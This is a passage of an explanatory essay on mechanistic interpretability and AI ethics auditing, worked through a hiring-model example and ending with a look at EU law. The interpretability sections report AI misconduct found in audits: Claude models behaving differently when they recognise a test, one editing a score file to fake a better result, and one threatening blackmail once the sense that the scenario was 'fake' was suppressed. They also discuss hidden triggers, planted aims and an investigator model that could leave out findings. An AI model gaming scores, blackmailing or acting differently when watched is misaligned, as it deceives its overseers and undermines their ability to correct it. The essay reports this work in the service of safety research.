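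Then there is the **computation that the tools leave unexplained**. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into an approximation ĥ and leaves a remainder, r = h − ĥ. Suppose it explains 90 per cent of the variance at the last layer. Variance depends on the square of length, so the remainder is about √0.1, or 32 per cent, as long as the activation (if the average activation is zero). The remainder's contribution to the yes-or-no score is

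(u_yes − u_no) · r

which can be as large as the two lengths multiplied together. If the activation has length 10 and u_yes − u_no has length 1, the contribution could reach 3.2. In the earlier patching example, swapping the bookkeeper's name changed her score by 1.2. The unread part of the activation would have room for that whole effect more than twice over.

A remainder that pointed in a random direction would shift the score far less, typically by about 0.05 with 4,096 dimensions. The auditor can also calculate the remainder's contribution directly for each application she has. But she can't assume that it stays small on applications she hasn't seen, because training minimises the autoencoder's average error over a huge number of texts. The autoencoder can omit a feature that matters in only one text in a million, such as a hidden trigger, and barely raise that average.

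**Long agent runs** multiply the number of feature activations an auditor has to interpret. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026), a blog post from an interpretability company, lists size, multi-step reasoning and the use of outside tools among the things that make deployed models harder to work with than the usual research models. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. An agent that works for 5,000 turns of 500 tokens, with 100 features active on each token, would produce 250 million feature activations in a single layer.

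As a remedy, the same update tries averaging the residual stream over each turn and training the autoencoder on the averages. In the example, this would leave 500,000 feature activations. The researchers tested the method on a small Qwen model. When the model got a number puzzle wrong, the ordinary autoencoder mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version showed a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the better full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. However, they were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74 per cent correct compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features.

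Averaging is risky, though, when an auditor wants to show that something is absent, because it dilutes brief events. If the only sign of concealment is on one token in 500, averaging reduces it to 1/500 of its strength. Models also usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so even if an auditor explained all 5,000 turns of one run, the next run might go differently.

Finally, **human effort** limits how many decisions anyone can explain. Suppose one attribution graph takes an analyst two hours. Graphs for all 400 applicants to the bookkeeping job would take 800 hours, so the auditor would probably take a sample. If she explained 30 randomly chosen decisions and found no fault, the 3/n rule would put the share of faulty decisions below about 10 per cent. But if only a quarter of her attempts succeeded, she would have to try about 120 decisions to get 30 explanations.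 Those 30 would probably be the simpler decisions, so the sample would not be random and the rule would not apply.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the progress of ambitious work, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour the team now cared about, which involved large models, long written reasoning and agents. The team now chooses narrower problems and measures progress by whether a method succeeds at a specific task, such as discovering an aim planted in a model.

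Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and reduced the reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered if it was still above zero. They see no sign that the error will disappear. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Using autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team advises them to build a dataset for it and try the simplest methods first.

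Their main example is from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

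Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding can still be useful. Here it was enough to overturn a clean test result, but not to establish another clean result or even a reliable rate, because the steering only partly removed the model's recognition of the tests.

The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and calls it one bet among several. Nanda had sounded more pessimistic in an interview earlier in 2025. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, wrote that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

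Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey said on 3 December 2026 that the team used to mainly try to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring and incident investigations, alongside basic research on how models reason and generalise.

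Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic has had real incidents to explain, and the team worries that monitors will learn less and less from models' written reasoning, as OpenAI has reported of GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have two of the teams best placed to attempt complete reverse-engineering. Neither has shown that it is impossible, but an auditor shouldn't plan on receiving a complete account of a frontier model from either.

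### The J-space

Some of Anthropic's newer research describes a model at a coarser level than single features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the last layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J_ℓ. The lens then computes

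word scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation, norm is a rescaling step and W contains the stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. A word can score highly even if the model never writes it. The researchers call the activations that one can build from a small number of these word directions the J-space.

Researchers tested the J-space's influence by swapping one word direction for another. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6.

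Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the full paper, reports that the J-space makes up under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity and can hold a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers deleted the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage about as well as before.

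Low coverage would matter much less if that tenth contained everything an auditor cared about, and for some faults it does seem to contain the evidence. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead of improving the system. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive and never took it. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

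A decision about a job application may not require the J-space, because a yes-or-no answer based on facts in a document resembles the tasks that Claude could do without it. A model might therefore penalise the bookkeeper for her employment gap without "gap" or "illness" appearing in the lens. To find out, the auditor would have to delete the J-space and see whether the penalty remained. If it did, the auditor could conclude little about how the model treats gaps from the absence of those words in the lens.

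The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. According to the paper, the lens "only approximately and incompletely captures" the structure it is meant to measure. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that discards some of the noisiest data, and reports that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

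### Are single neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. That example helped persuade people that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. He now believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

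His wider explanation is that neurons branch out as they learn. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron may mistake it for an arbitrary mixture. If he is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than researchers thought, and researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

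In Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable. He calls the new figures preliminary. They depend on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job.

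In November, his colleagues supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called "experts". When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. So on a given token, the model's prediction seems to depend mostly on a small minority of those neurons.

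Support also came from outside the company. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

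Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave a more detailed reply, repeating the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. With the permitted rise in error fixed at 2.9 per cent, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original experiment had also left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the share that Tigges and colleagues had kept rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

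These numbers make an absence claim hard to support even if Cammarata is right about single neurons. If 3 per cent of 286,000 neurons are not understood, about 8,600 unexplained neurons contribute to each token. The two figures come from different models, so this only indicates the scale. The auditor would also have to work out how the other 277,000 neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

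The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A method's success on ordinary text is weaker evidence about those situations. The 2.9 per cent rise in error is also an average, so it would barely change even if Tigges and colleagues had switched off a weak activation that decides one application in ten thousand.

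Readable neurons already look useful for finding faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. However, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

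### Letting AI write the explanations

No human team could describe hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers increasingly use AI agents. The agents form a hypothesis about a component, test it with experiments and write a description. This approach, called automated interpretability, could make human effort much less of a limit on how much of a model can be analysed.

In tests by Tigges and colleagues, another model could use a neuron's description alone to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted values, they undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. The agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

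The last test is especially helpful to an auditor because she can run the text through the model and measure the activation herself, without having to trust the agent. A test that compares against random text is much easier to pass. Suppose a neuron responds only to clauses about ending a contract, and the agent describes it as responding to legal language. Random text seldom contains either, so the description would score well. But an auditor who relied on it would wrongly expect the neuron to respond to a mention of a job applicant's law degree.

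Automated checking can also miss errors if similar models write and judge the descriptions, because they may make the same mistakes. In an extreme case, one natural language autoencoder worked well even though nearly all of its descriptions were false.

The auditor can estimate how often an AI investigator misses faults by testing it on models with planted ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an investigator a natural language autoencoder, and it found a planted aim in at most 15 per cent of attempts when it had no access to the training data. If it never raised false alarms, a single search that found nothing would lower the odds of such an aim by at most 15 per cent. Repeating the search would help only to the extent that the attempts failed for different reasons. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

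The problem is harder if the AI that does the explaining has a hidden aim itself. Analysing a frontier model may require another model of similar ability, perhaps from the same developer and with much of the same training. An auditor could catch a false claim about a neuron with an experiment, but if the investigating model left an important neuron out of its report, she would have no claim to test. She could ask a model from another developer to repeat the search, and have people examine a random sample of the components that neither model mentioned. But if there were 30 million features, about 30,000 important ones could remain undetected even if a sample of 3,000 revealed no problems.

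## Does knowing the mechanism show that a decision was ethical?

Suppose an auditor had a complete and correct account of how the employer's model ranked the bookkeeper 212th. The model detected her eighteen-month employment gap, inferred that her knowledge of accounting software was out of date, and lowered her score by 0.9. Her name and sex had no effect. Without the gap, she would have ranked 30th, and a recruiter would have read her application.

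The auditor can now tell her exactly what counted against her. But she may reply that she spent those months looking after her dying father, that she could relearn the software in a week, and that nobody should lose a job over that. A more detailed account of the mechanism would not resolve this complaint, because she already knows how the model ranked her and wants to know whether the ranking was right.

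### Explaining and justifying

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation gives the causes of the decision, while a justification shows why the decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

Philosophers make a related distinction between motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which the decision-maker acted, and normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the decision, whoever or whatever made it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason fully explains what he did. But donating put other people at risk, and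 he could have gone to his doctor instead, so on balance he had most reason not to donate.

The two kinds of reason can also differ when the decision is right. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because of his accent, and the applicant's qualifications later turn out to be forged, there was a good reason to reject him, but the recruiter did not act on it. For a language model, "motivating reason" has to cover whatever consideration determined the output, whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

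A true explanation can also mislead through its choice of comparison. Miller reports that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

If the auditor compares the bookkeeper's application with an identical one that has no employment gap, the gap explains the bookkeeper's rank. A comparison with the application ranked 40th might instead show that the other applicant's extra diploma made the difference. Both explanations are correct, and an employer facing a complaint about employment gaps would probably prefer to cite the diploma.

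### What the mechanism leaves out

The auditor needs a moral standard to judge the ranking, and she can't get one by studying the model. Babic and colleagues write that "we cannot derive values from facts". The model may represent what most people consider fair, but most people can be wrong. Slavery was wrong however many people supported it. Babic and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method in which people compare moral principles with public intuitions and revise both until they fit together.

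Careful people could accept every detail of the auditor's account and still disagree about whether the decision on the bookkeeper was ethical. One might hold that an employer owes applicants only an accurate estimate of how well they would do the job. Another might hold that nobody should be disadvantaged at work for having cared for a relative.

Even an agreed standard uses terms that do not correspond directly to features in the network, so someone must decide what those terms mean. Suppose the employer must rank applicants by merit, and the auditor finds a feature that tracks how recently an applicant has practised bookkeeping. The feature measures part of merit if merit means what someone can do on her first day, but it is nearly irrelevant if merit means what she can do after a month in the job. Similarly, a hospital that allocates treatment by need must decide whether need means how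 ill patients are now or how much they stand to gain from treatment.

A model's categories sometimes hide a value judgement. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that an algorithm that seems merely to diagnose a condition may depend on a judgement about what counts as a healthy or normal body. An auditor who labels one of its features "abnormal" adopts that judgement without examining it.

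Other relevant facts are not in the model. Babic and colleagues discuss a system that predicts when a patient will die, based loosely on one that Stanford researchers built for palliative care. A perfect explanation of the prediction would not settle whether the patient should be told the prediction. In the bookkeeper's case, the employer decided that recruiters would read only 40 applications. The network contains no record of that decision, of whether people consented to their résumés being used to train it, or of what happens to applicants after a rejection. It also could not show whether the employer should be using software to screen people.

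One proposal, called design publicity, would have organisations disclose this kind of information. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they would publish a system's goals, the values and trade-offs built into it, and the benchmarks for judging whether it succeeds. An auditor would look for most of this in contracts and design documents.

### The case for trusting a model nobody can explain

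Perhaps a decision can be justified without an explanation of how it was made. Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol in this way. Researchers do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but there is good evidence that it does, and the institutions that approve drugs have earned some trust.

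Their main analogy is with appeal courts. An appeal judge examines the trial judge's stated reasons and does not try to find out what really motivated the decision. Similarly, a patient who ranks low in the queue for a kidney should receive a moral justification for his ranking. It might compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of life with those of other patients.

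Durán and Jongsma (2021) defended the argument about reliability earlier, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They hold that a doctor can justifiably believe the output of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses if the system gets most doses right. Evidence of this can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that results do not depend on arbitrary details of the model, reviewing past successes and failures, and consulting experts.

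Durán and Jongsma add that a tool for making an algorithm transparent is usually another algorithm that nobody can fully follow, so the tool then needs explaining too. This is a fair objection to natural language autoencoders, which are themselves language models. It is a weaker objection to activation patching, which works on the original model and so doesn't require an auditor to trust a second network, though she may still misread the result.

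Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability does not justify acting on a result. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the prediction alone is not enough to determine which is right.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Judges and loan officers can give reasons, but their reasons don't reveal the mental processes behind their decisions, and people are often mistaken about their own motives. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that human credit decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on whether the decision-maker likes the applicant.

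Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. But they think the explanation should refer to beliefs and aims, as people's explanations to one another do, instead of describing a system's internals. In later work, Zerilli considers when a decision calls for a deeper explanation.

### Requirements about grounds

These arguments make a convincing case that not every decision needs a mechanistic explanation, but they are much weaker where a moral requirement concerns the grounds on which a decision was made. Babic and colleagues themselves allow that a patient's race, ethnicity or religion perhaps should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. A good moral case for the patient's position can't establish whether race entered into the decision, because that depends on how the system reached it.

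Their analogy has the same difficulty. In a footnote, they accept that an appeal court would want to know whether the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this an extreme exception, but hidden improper influence is one of the main things an auditor looks for. A trial judge also has to write down reasons before anyone appeals. If an employer writes its reasons only after a complaint, it can choose whichever ones sound best. Nearly all of the 360 rejected applications will have some weakness the employer could cite as a respectable reason, whether or not it affected the ranking.

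Babic and colleagues answer that a stated justification at least gives critics something to challenge. That is true, but critics who can't compare the justification with the actual grounds for the decision can challenge only its quality. The employer might offer an excellent reason that played no part in the decision.

A justification can depend on an explanation, as an example from Babic and colleagues shows. They imagine a kidney queue of 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The white patients fill the first 50 places. This looks indefensible, but Babic and colleagues suggest that someone might defend it if a fair lottery had assigned each place. That defence depends on a claim about how the queue arose. There are about 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 places equally between two groups, so a fair lottery would produce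 this division about once in 10²⁹ attempts. The outcome is therefore overwhelming evidence that there was no such lottery.

They also describe an organ-allocation algorithm that is transparent and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not always create trust. But here understanding the system exposes the fault, which a check on overall outcomes might miss if few patients drive such cars.

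An auditor can sometimes establish a decision's grounds without the model's internals, by changing a patient's stated race or car and running the algorithm again. The internals become useful when this test can't separate two considerations. Removing an employment gap, for example, removes both a sign of lost practice and a possible sign of illness. The detailed criticism in *Justifiability and AI* concerns LIME and SHAP, which approximate a model from its inputs and outputs, so it does not show that patching would fail to separate such considerations.

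### Trust when circumstances change

Reliability is a record of past performance, and an auditor also needs to know whether that performance will continue. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that assesses the severity of cancer. Patients in one postcode live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is ambiguous, the algorithm correctly rates the cancer as serious for those patients. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on rating ambiguous cases there as serious, and some of those patients will have operations they don't need.

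Overtreatment is hard to notice afterwards, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it. But someone who knew that the algorithm relied on the postcode could have predicted the problem when the factory closed, and would have known when to order the trial. Véliz and colleagues also note that aspirin, unlike many algorithms, works the same way from year to year.

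The bookkeeper's employer could face a similar change. If the model lowers scores for employment gaps because it treats them as a sign of dismissal for poor work, its predictions might be accurate in an ordinary year but would get worse after a large local firm closed and put hundreds of competent people out of work. A model that treated gaps as lost practice might predict equally well before the closure and be less affected by it.

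The need to predict new cases also answers the argument from double standards. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people have long experience of how human judgement goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before.

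Hill may overstate how uniform people are, since recruiters' prejudices vary a good deal. That variation gives applicants some protection, because someone whom one recruiter dislikes can try another employer. But a fault in a widely used model can count against the applicant at every employer that uses it. This is a reason to examine the model more closely than any single recruiter, though repeated testing might meet that need as well as an explanation would.

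### What different requirements need

Whether internal evidence is useful therefore depends on what an ethical requirement is about. Some requirements restrict the grounds of a decision, and others concern its outcomes or the procedure around it. Still others concern a system's lasting tendencies across cases, including ones that have not yet come up.

| Requirement concerns | Example in hiring | What internal evidence can settle | What needs other evidence |
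|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | An applicant's sex must not affect her score | Whether a representation of sex changed the score on the inputs tested, and by how much | Whether a permitted ground is a good one |
| Outcomes | The system must not shut out people who could do the job | What in the model produces a known pattern of rejections | Whether the pattern exists, who could have done the job, and whether the result is fair |
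| Procedure | All applicants must face the same criteria and be able to appeal | Whether two versions of the model use the same criteria | Which version processed an application, and whether anyone considered an appeal |
| Lasting dispositions | The model must go on ignoring sex when prompts or applicants change | How the model is likely to treat new cases, as far as the explanation reaches | Whether it behaves this way in use, and whether an unexplained part could change its behaviour |

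On the account the auditor has of the bookkeeper's rejection, the employer has met the requirement about grounds. Her sex had no effect, and the model responded to lost practice, which an employer may reasonably consider. Now suppose that the 400 applicants are 200 women and 200 men, and that 64 of the women and 16 of the men have long gaps. The penalty keeps all 80 of them out of the top 40. If the other 320 have an equal chance, each has a one-in-eight chance of a place, so on average

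women: 136 ÷ 8 = 17 places

men: 184 ÷ 8 = 23 places

Without the penalty, and with everyone's chances equal, the average would be 20 each.

Suppose also that a week's training would bring people with gaps up to the standard of everyone else. The employer has then excluded 80 people, most of them women, over a difference it could have removed in a week. The outcome is unfair even though every step in the model used a permitted and relevant fact. If the training took two years, the employer would have a much better defence, but the activations and scores would be the same. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor has to find out how people with gaps perform after training.

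An employer can also break the rule about grounds without changing the outcome. If the model had taken 0.2 off the bookkeeper's score because she is a woman, but she would have ranked 190th without that deduction, the recruiters would not have read her application either way. An auditor who checked only whether she reached the top 40 would miss the violation, but a comparison of scores or a patching experiment could find it.

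The procedure might also be unfair. The application form may have had no space for explaining a gap, so the model never received the fact that she had been caring for her father. A complete account of the model's computation would show how it used the information it received, but someone would still have to notice what the form left out.

Babic and colleagues give another example of a procedural fault. A clinic treats the sickest patients first, finds that most of them are white, and switches halfway through to treating the poorest first. The final totals look balanced, but patients in the two halves faced different rules. If an employer replaced its model halfway through recruitment, an auditor could compare how the two versions handle gaps, then use the employer's records to see which version ranked each applicant.

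The bookkeeper may also want to know whether the model will treat the next carer the same way, which is a question about the model's disposition. A correct explanation gives the auditor some basis for predicting this, because it identifies what the model responds to. But in practice, a claim that the model will never do something has all the difficulties of an absence claim.

### Reading beliefs and goals

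Most interpretability methods find concepts, but moral judgements often depend on whole thoughts. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" or in one that represents "don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the thought also matters, since believing that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from having that as a goal.

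Chalmers therefore wants researchers to recover a system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant attitudes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces a sample log in which a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move would win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

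Chalmers uses "attitudes" in a broad sense to avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds. In this sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as a goal. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which would be in a network's activations, from standing attitudes, which would be in its weights. A log of the bookkeeper's application would mostly capture active attitudes, so an auditor interested in lasting dispositions would also need to study the weights.

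A reliable log would be much better than a list of features. One log might show that the model judged the bookkeeper's skills to be out of date and that its goal was to find skilled staff. Another might show that it judged her likely to have family duties and that its goal was to avoid people who have them. The score could be the same in both cases, but most people would condemn the second much more strongly. Even a perfect log, though, would contain only motivating reasons, so the auditor would still have to decide whether the first model's goal justified the penalty.

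There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies a problem from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson to AI agents. On their approach, an interpreter assigns whichever beliefs and desires make the best sense of an agent. But several incompatible sets might do this equally well, even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is rational. The log would then partly reflect the interpreter's choices.

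In the hiring example, auditors might be able to choose between the two logs by experiment. The first log fits better if patching the representation of lost practice removes the penalty and patching the one for family duties has no effect. The abstract does not show that such questions about real models would remain unresolved after every possible experiment, but it gives auditors a reason to test rival interpretations before reporting one.

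Williams and colleagues describe a more modest approach. They cite the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who propose four criteria for calling something in a language model a belief. One is that the information must drive the model's behaviour in a way that fits its content. The criteria can be met to different degrees, so an auditor could report how far a representation of lost practice behaved like a belief without having to claim that the model believed anything.

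### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, describe their method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat each neuron as a reason that supports or opposes various propositions. The method starts with a set of possible situations, such as a sample of job applications, and records the neuron's activation in each. It then multiplies the probability of each situation by e raised to that activation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The neuron's support for a proposition A is

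strength = ½ log(odds of A afterwards ÷ odds of A before)

For example, suppose there are four equally likely applications, two of which have an employment gap. A neuron has an activation of 1 on the applications with a gap and −1 on the others. It raises the odds of a gap from 1 to e ÷ e⁻¹, or about 7.4, so it supports "this applicant has a gap" with a strength of ½ log(e ÷ e⁻¹) = 1.

If the two applicants with gaps are also the only women in the sample, the neuron also supports "this applicant is a woman" with a strength of 1. Like a probe, the method therefore depends on carefully chosen examples, but it does not require training a second network.

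Hornischer and Leitgeb tested it on a language model with half a billion parameters that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They changed ten of the 896 coordinates in the last layer, the five that most strongly supported the model's answer and the five that most strongly opposed it. This reversed 97.9 per cent of correct "positive" answers and 98.6 per cent of correct "negative" ones. But for the supporting coordinates, they subtracted five or seven times the current activation from its average. As with steering, the effect of such a large change is only weak evidence of what determined the original answer.

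Hornischer and Leitgeb also tried to make a model fairer. Their small networks used 2018 census data for Alabama to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold. They trained some of these networks so that the output supported a positive prediction equally strongly for both sexes. With a threshold of $25,000, this improved the score on their new fairness measure without reducing accuracy. With a threshold of $50,000, the ordinary network already had a perfect score. An auditor could calculate this measure without looking at the rest of the network, since it uses only the output neuron.

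Hornischer and Leitgeb make clear that the reasons in this theory are epistemic, meaning reasons to believe something. A hiring model might contain a neuron that strongly supports "this applicant will leave within a year" whenever the applicant has young children. The neuron would count as a strong reason because it makes the proposition more probable within the interpretation of the network, even if applicants with young children stay as long as anyone else. Even if the prediction were accurate, the employer would still need a practical reason, meaning a reason to act on it.

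### Where philosophy comes in

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need to work with philosophers throughout their research. Their best example for an auditor is a set of three imaginary circuits that all withhold information. One hides the model's ability to write malicious software when it detects an inspection by a regulator. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis when a user describes chest pain, and directs the user to emergency care.

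A researcher looking for concealment might label all three "deceptive". But developers should probably remove the first, keep the second and third, and check that the third recognises emergencies correctly. To tell them apart, the researcher has to ask who is missing the information, whether they have a right to it, and what happens to them without it. Williams and colleagues think that philosophical work on manipulation and deception can help answer these questions. It won't always produce agreement, but their three cases are clear enough that most people would reach the same verdict on each.

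They also argue that a network has no single true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole animals depending on what they want to explain, and researchers can likewise divide a network at different levels. An ethics audit may therefore need a different division from one used to predict scores. A single feature for employment gaps might predict the bookkeeper's score well. But if the employer's standard protects people who took time off to care for a relative and not people who took time off to travel, the auditor needs to know whether the model distinguishes between them. She can check this only after someone has decided that the difference matters.

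## What evidence could support a certificate, and who could check it?

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer decides that time spent caring for a relative must not count against an applicant, and asks an auditor to certify that its software follows this rule. The auditor must decide what evidence would justify certifying it, and she needs enough access to the model to collect that evidence. People who read the certificate also need a reason to trust her. The law does little to settle what evidence, access or grounds for trust are required.

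### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it properly. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output and to override it. Neither article specifies how closely an interpretation must match the model's computation. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, a saliency map could satisfy the wording of Article 14 without supporting a strong claim about the model.

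A provider of hiring software may not need an outside auditor, because Article 43 lets it assess its own compliance. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) criticised the draft act for offering no guidance on how to certify that a system is transparent. They also noted that someone may have to certify the tools used to explain the system. Articles 13 and 14 will not bind providers of hiring software until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties.

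Article 86 is closer to what the bookkeeper wants. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and of the decision's main elements. Her employer owes her this explanation but may know little more about the model than she does.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also gives people rights over automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not just to hand over the algorithm, which the customer could not understand. A company that claims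 trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a respectable reason that the company thought of afterwards. But a paired test can provide the kind of explanation the Court suggested without any study of the model's internals.

Two other laws cover the most capable general models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in these assessments, but they don't have to hire any. The state's attorney general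 can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 has none.

None of these laws requires mechanistic evidence. Article 55 could require it if internal tests become part of the state of the art, but today a developer can comply with behavioural tests and documents.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor's access limits what she can find out. The levels they describe look like this for the job-application model:

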